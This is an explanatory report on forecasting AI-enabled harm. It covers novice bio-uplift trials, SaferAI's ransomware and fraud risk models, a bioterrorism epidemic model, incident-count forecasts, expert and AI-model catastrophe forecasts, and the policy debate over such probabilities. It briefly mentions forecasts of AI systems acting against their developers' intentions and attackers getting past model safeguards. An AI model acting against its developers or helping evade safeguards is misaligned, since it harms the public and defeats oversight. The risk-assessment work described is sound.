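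The trial provides little evidence about trained attackers. AI may help them more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or it may help them less because they already know most of the information it could provide. Zhang therefore argues that evaluators should state in advance what kind of attacker they have in mind, including that person's knowledge, money, organisation and time.

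A benchmark is most useful for forecasting while models still fail it. A model that knows less than a specialist is unlikely to turn a novice into one, so a low score is good evidence of low risk. Once models outscore the experts, the benchmark no longer provides that evidence, but a high score doesn't establish danger either. OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as high capability in biology in July 2025, while Active Site's trial was still running and nobody knew how much AI was helping the novices in it.

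One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, proposes running a large trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean, and using the benchmarks to assess individual models in between. Time is a bigger obstacle to this than money. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, compared with an estimated 0.4 million for the virology test and 2.9 million for another biology benchmark. But developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The co-author accepts that a developer may have to release a model before the trial that would show whether its safeguards are strong enough. That is tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

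## Risk models that turn test scores into expected harm

To estimate expected deaths from a virology score or a laboratory trial, a forecaster needs a risk model, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. The table uses invented figures to show a small model for invoice fraud, in which criminals trick firms into paying false bills.

| | Without AI | With AI |
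|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$10 million** | **$30 million** |

Now suppose that each of the three inputs with AI could be three times too high or too low. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the loss could be as low as $1.1 million or as high as $810 million. Independent errors partly cancel out. If each input has a 90% chance of being within its threefold range, and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, 90% of the results of a Monte Carlo simulation will fall between about $4.5 million and $200 million. Half of the results will be below $30 million, the figure that simple multiplication gives, but a few very high results raise the average, which is the expected loss, to about $59 million.

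The ratio between the two columns can be more reliable than either total. If the true damage is $600,000 per success, both totals triple, but the loss with AI is still three times the loss without it.

### Nine models of AI-assisted hacking

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted hacking as part of a project led by the French non-profit SaferAI. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical. The nine scenarios range from amateurs committing invoice fraud to a leading state stealing missile designs. They also left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of all hacking.

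Next, they divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It has 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and copying data out. In the models, an attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁)

They then estimated the risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, the calculation was:

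10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are rough. The damage estimate includes an expected ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, although one survey suggested that more than half of victims pay. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis had estimated $813 million for 2024, so the baseline is at least plausible. No similar check exists for the estimates with AI.

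To add AI, Murray and colleagues linked the uncertain factors in each model to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones. The experts then estimated, for example, how often a gang with this AI would get into a firm's network. Some of the links are weak. The researchers linked ransom size to Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but they concede that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

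Nine human experts made these estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each gave 50 sets of figures, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took too long to repeat for every scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts for all nine scenarios.

Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves some of the correlation between the values, since an expert who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may expect the same at others.

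### Current and saturated benchmarks

The models compare two levels of AI capability. The current level is that of October 2025, based on scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the saturated level, AI can solve even the hardest tasks the experts considered. The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on small firms.

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
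|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs (most likely) | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year (most likely) | 215 | 250 |
| Yearly loss (most likely) | $103 million | $196 million |
| Yearly loss (5th to 95th percentile) | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million with AI and the $102 million without it are different kinds of figure, even though they are almost equal. The baseline is the product of best guesses. The figure with AI is the most likely result of a simulation whose results are very lopsided. Their average would be roughly $450 million if they followed a bell curve on a log scale.

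Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing averages. By that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur invoice fraud. AI that saturates the benchmarks would increase them further. The estimates for that AI are probably the better guide to late 2026, when models were already breaking into AISI's hardened simulated network.

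Going from current to saturated AI roughly doubles the most likely loss, but the uncertainty is much larger, since the top of each range is about 100 to 200 times the bottom. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract the police. They may have underrated the effect of more attempts, given the NCSC's report that AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper in autumn 2026.

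### Human and simulated experts

For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's figures for attackers, attacks per attacker and damage per attack are each half the other's, its total will be an eighth of the other's. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

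But the humans weren't necessarily right. Only nine of the 43 experts invited took part. One of them put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for a factor however capable the AI was. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

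No data on real attacks show which group was more accurate. But eight of the nine results rely only on simulated experts, who Murray and colleagues think may systematically underestimate the risk.

### Why the risk sometimes fell

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses fell in two scenarios: ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but they could presumably stop using a tool that made them less effective.

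The fall may instead come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the models use a distribution whose average depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here is how an increase can turn into a decrease, with invented figures in millions of dollars:

- Without AI, the most likely damage is 1, with a range of 0.5 to 10: (0.5 + 4 + 10) / 6 ≈ 2.4
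- With AI, the most likely damage is 1.2, with a range of 0.8 to 2: (0.8 + 4.8 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.3

The expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage by 20%, but the average damage falls by almost half because the range no longer includes very bad outcomes. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help rank risks. But even a ranking could be wrong if widening or narrowing a range can change the sign of a result.

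### A model of bioterrorism

In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimated the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. His model is simpler than SaferAI's and draws on historical cases, expert estimates and reference classes (groups of similar past events whose frequency serves as a starting point).

Righetti considers what would happen if AI raised the share of people with science or engineering degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enabled them to plan a worrying attack. The chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, or from about 1.5% to 9.6% over a decade. He estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

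This doesn't mean that 12,000 people would die in a typical year. If AI changes only how likely an epidemic is, the figures imply an average death toll of:

12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million per epidemic

In most years there would be no deaths, so the expected harm depends heavily on how severe a rare epidemic would be. There are few past cases from which to estimate that severity.

The laboratory trial of 153 novices suggests that mid-2025 models did not meet Righetti's condition, although its confidence interval just includes a 10-point rise. Righetti also finds that safeguards could lower the risk significantly, and that the risk would be higher if AI or other tools helped attackers discover new viruses.

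Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they saw Righetti's estimates before making their own. Murray and colleagues warn of this problem, called anchoring, in their own expert reviews. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated a fairly similar increase, but for any large human-caused epidemic and under different assumptions about AI.

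### The scenario inside the calculation

These models need scenarios to connect measurements with harm, although OpenAI had wanted to move beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements. The ransomware model is based on a scenario in which ten gangs enter firms' networks through flaws in public websites, copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand money. This scenario determines which quantities the experts have to estimate.

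It also affects the answer. Suppose a gang has a 30% chance of getting in through a website and, independently, a 30% chance of getting in by tricking an employee. If it tries both, its chance of getting in is:

0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%

A model that includes only the website will give 30%, however good the data on websites are. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk assessment needs scenarios to give a full picture of risk and estimates to help people weigh one risk against another.

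### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Modellers can only include disasters that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should regularly imagine possible AI disasters and another should estimate how likely and costly they are.

They take the idea from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to imagine a kind of attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The government specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination, and the insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

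For AI, writers would produce a similarly detailed story, such as a terrorist using a model's advice to make a nerve agent and release it on the New York subway. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, would then estimate its yearly frequency λ and average loss ξ. The organisers would add the result to a running total, publish it and commission another story:

expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

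An imagined disaster that would happen once every 200 years on average, with an average loss of $20 billion, adds $100 million to expected annual losses. An analyst who counts only past events would leave it out. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should limit exaggeration. A writer may come to believe a story after working on it for weeks, but the underwriters can still judge it almost impossible. If the underwriters are too anxious themselves, this won't work, and one frightening story could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban a technology.

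Carpenter and colleagues also argue mathematically that analysts who don't speculate will underestimate risk. However, they measure the shortfall against their own procedure's estimate, and they assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. That assumption is hard to establish for events that have never happened. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked to estimate losses but not probabilities.

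The procedure could still be useful without accurate probabilities, because a detailed story can show where to intervene. In the subway example, security agencies might watch for suspicious questions to AI models and then check laboratories for the necessary materials. But publishing the stories could give attackers ideas.

### Counting past incidents

Records of real events can provide a base rate, the frequency from which a forecaster starts. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and lists 233 incidents for 2024. In January 2026, researchers used the database to forecast that the yearly number would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. If that takes five years, incidents would grow by 43% to 62% a year.

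The researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts, and let the growth rate change around 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster. A simple version of such a model is:

log(expected incidents) = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − 2021)

Here t is the year, b sets the growth rate before 2021, and b + c sets it afterwards. A second statistical model split the total by type of incident, with malicious use, misinformation and system failures growing fastest.

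In a back-test on 2022 to 2024, the method did not beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better than that baseline in 2024, when incidents surged. The width of the forecast range is based on the errors from this test, so the same years can't be used to check that the range is right. The method also assumes that growth will continue without levelling off, which becomes less likely the further ahead the forecast goes.

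The forecast predicts the number of recorded incidents, which can rise without any change in the number of real ones. If the database captures 10% of incidents today and 20% in 2030, a sixfold rise in recorded incidents would mean only a threefold rise in real ones. One person compiled half of the reports, so that person's interests could affect which types of incident seem common.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems that came up at a workshop with 22 experts. Developers may publicise their successes and not their failures. Reports often don't specify which AI tools were involved, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Damage estimates also vary widely between sources, which makes it difficult to back-test a model of expected losses. As attackers adopt AI in ways investigators can't see, it will also become harder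 to find attacks without AI to serve as a baseline.

### Objections and replies

Some of the most worrying attacks may be missing from the models. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with attacks that don't yet happen, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant. The baseline for such an attack is zero, so there is nothing for AI to multiply, and the models underestimate the total risk. But they also leave out improvements in defence and the safeguards on AI models, which inflates the estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of 2025. If safeguards improve, modellers could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

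Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with another that includes defences from the start. The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination, to estimate the chance that harm will exceed a set limit. The network can become very large, since a yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

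A deeper objection is that some of the estimates are based on other estimates. In SaferAI's models, AI helped to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and simulated experts then used that ranking to estimate what attackers could do. Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any factor in the models. They argue that publishing specific numbers at least lets experts see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to build the models, but the totals may still be inaccurate.

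Errors in different factors may also be related. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, with little justification. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and experts can hardly estimate all of those relationships. In the invoice fraud example, assuming independence lowers the top of the range from $810 million to about $200 million. Several of these researchers helped build the SaferAI models, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

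Rare disasters are another problem, because they can account for most of the expected harm. If 99 attacks out of 100 cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. But a record of 50 attacks has a 60% chance of containing no $1 billion attack, in which case the average in the record would be $1 million. Experts who base their estimates on typical cases will also underestimate the average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and say that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount, rather than the average.

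The choice of statistic could soon matter to regulators. Jackson and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods but doesn't define them. If a regulator limited ransomware losses among small firms to $200 million a year, a developer could meet the limit by reporting SaferAI's most likely figure of $103 million, even though the average from the same simulation is probably more than $400 million.

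## Forecasts of catastrophe by expert panels and by AI models

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly, without working through the steps of a risk model. The Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing panel of people for these estimates in 2025, and a group of AI models in September 2026. Most of the answers concern 2050 or 2100. For now, the only way to test these forecasters is to see how they did on questions that have already resolved.

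### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel has three groups: experts such as computer scientists and economists, about 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they answer monthly surveys and explain their reasoning. The institute publishes each group's median and plans to continue the surveys for three years, so it can repeat questions and see how opinion changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at the institute, compares tracking risk forecasts to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s.

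For many questions, panelists estimate the risk separately under different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Separate estimates help distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be in a given scenario.

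The questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers to one question as the probabilities of the scenarios, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that each scenario had come true. A panelist could be sure that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario without giving that scenario a 25% chance. The institute corrected the mistake after readers noticed it.

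### The ninth survey

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The table takes the estimates for slow and rapid progress from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the overall estimates from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

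| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute calls the difference between slow and rapid progress roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever grow to this size, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

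Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, respondents gave five kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even with practical precautions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, those experts looked five years ahead and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or serious harm to democracy. The panel's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths.

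The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 16% chance of the event by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. People can check these forecasts fairly soon. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

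Forecasts of cybercrime losses will be the quickest to check. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Median expert's forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Both rows show lower losses in 2031 than a simple extrapolation would. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and six more years at that rate would take them to about $87 billion. The median expert expected growth of only about 22% a year, even if AI progress is rapid. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September makes a slowdown less safe to assume than it was in June, though growth may well slow.

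Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

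### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, on 11 September 2026. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index, with at most one per model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the weekly procedure, in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the most important sources. The institute then publishes the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two. Besides catastrophes, the models forecast harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

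| Chance that at least 10% of humanity dies | AI models, September 2026 | Median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next 12 months. More than 90% of the estimated risk between now and 2050 falls after 2030, which is too far ahead for anyone to extend today's trends in test scores with confidence.

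The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6%, so both were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four models therefore roughly agreed, but their agreement is weak evidence because all four come from two companies and can find the same articles, including surveys of experts, when they search the web.

AIRO also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. In September, the models' median forecast for the top score on Epoch AI's index on 10 March 2027 was 176. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 172.5 for that date, so the models expected progress to be faster than the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which suggests the models may be right.

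Each model then assumed that the top score would equal the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level with a one in four chance of being exceeded according to that forecast. This raised the forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. This ratio compares an ordinary surprise over six months with no surprise, while the panel's much larger ratio for 2030 compares two very different worlds.

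### AI forecasters against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts AI forecasts mainly because of results on its benchmark, ForecastBench. The benchmark's dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the leading models. According to the institute, AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

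Results from Metaculus are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of the platform's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

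In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to top human performance but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He has worked with one of the competing companies.

Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, though they normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so a good score may come from copying those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably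 beaten the market price. The market questions therefore can't show that either humans or AI add much to the market.

The complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, because its professionals competed in the same season as the AI systems. Together, the results are good evidence that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top humans on ordinary questions.

### Rare, distant and conditional questions

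According to de Neufville, the main advantage of an AI system is that it can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. It can look up how often similar events have happened and check every detail of a question. Such research helps much less with an event that has never happened. Many superforecasters similarly noted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that AI does well on questions with plenty of data and struggles where data are sparse.

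Human crowds have uneven forecasting records too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Conditional questions appear to be harder for AI than ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the institute found AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts told Alexander they expected gradual improvement. A new test is due in a few months.

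Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a government's decision would have. For example, the panel's median expert expected cybercrime to cause $31 billion in losses in 2026 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and $25 billion if it is slow. AI capabilities in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, so experts presumably reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have better hacking tools in 2026. Similarly, AIRO's factor of 1.42 doesn't measure how much safer the world would be if a government slowed AI down. Fast progress may go together with other dangers, such as companies cutting corners to stay ahead, and a law that slowed progress might not reduce those.

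Researchers at the institute are studying such effects with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with real history.

### The record on AI itself

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He had joined the institute's panel in August 2025, and his comparison includes some of his own forecasts, which were bolder than most.

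| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
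| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these famous open problems in September 2026. The panel's experts had come closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but that is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

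Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did better. Company leaders, who have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, and most of them correctly expected that AI would have little effect on output and employment by now.

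Todd traces his errors partly to assuming a pace halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one since. He also thought in percentage points instead of odds. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4%. Three more gains of two points would take it to 10%, but if the odds doubled three more times, it would reach 25%.

His review is informal, and he had argued in early 2025 that AI might soon match humans generally. The forecasts are also correlated, because a single acceleration in AI progress could make nearly all of them too low. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, provides a more systematic check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave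 to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on all four, but this may not reflect deeper insight into AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and experts overestimated it more. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect technology in general to advance faster than superforecasters do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

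Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group medians did better than individuals but did not beat extending the trend.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

When the institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Agreement about the distant future among the people who had predicted the near future best would have been useful evidence, but the institute did not find it.

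This is a weak test for AI, because many of the questions were about other subjects. Experts had been less wrong about AI than superforecasters, and they were also more worried. Hadshar and the institute reported that experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.13%. But four related results are too few to show that the more worried group is right about 2100. The experts on the current panel put the same risk at 5%, even though AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2022. They are largely different people from the earlier experts, which may explain the lower estimate.

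More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They start from the premise that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting open models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. If the justification is a probability, someone must be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources and reject them all.

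Forecasters usually estimate probabilities from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of events for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Data about AI itself has a similar limitation. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the kind that worries people.

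Forecasters can sometimes rely on a theory when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. No tested theory connects AI progress to extinction in this way.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe rely on personal judgement, and those judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation rather than models or special evidence.

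Their last premise is that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. They need it because a good record on other questions could otherwise justify trust in someone's judgement. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

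This number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. AI systems could easily answer that many, but the score would mean little unless the events resembled an AI catastrophe, and hardly any do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high. People who believe AI will be powerful are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, which suggests that they don't exaggerate AI in general, though they could still be exaggerating its dangers.

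The essay accepts forecasts of milestones that people can check, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. For extinction risk, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restricting AI development.

### Replies to the argument

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that a decision implies a probability even if no one writes it down. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much.

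Some invented numbers show what a decision can imply. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth its cost if the probability without it exceeds

p = cost / (0.5 × $100 trillion)

- For a measure that costs $1 billion: p = 0.002%
- For a measure that costs $1 trillion: p = 2%

A government that rejects the cheap measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.002%, far lower than the median expert's forecast of 2% for 2050. Whether the right figure is 1% or 6% hardly matters for that measure, but it determines whether the expensive one is worth adopting, so the objection that the numbers are unreliable is much stronger there.

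A reader's comment under the essay adds that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also choose policies that would help if it turned out to be high. Some panelists thought a catastrophe unlikely because they expected governments to step in first. If officials did nothing because the estimates were low, one of the reasons for those estimates would no longer hold.

Hickman's other reply is that forecasters can agree on near-term events that would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first person thinks there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the first person's estimate would rise to one in a thousand and the second's to 10.2%. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it is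 one in 100,000, so the first person's original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. The error somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had only said "very unlikely" and "worrying".

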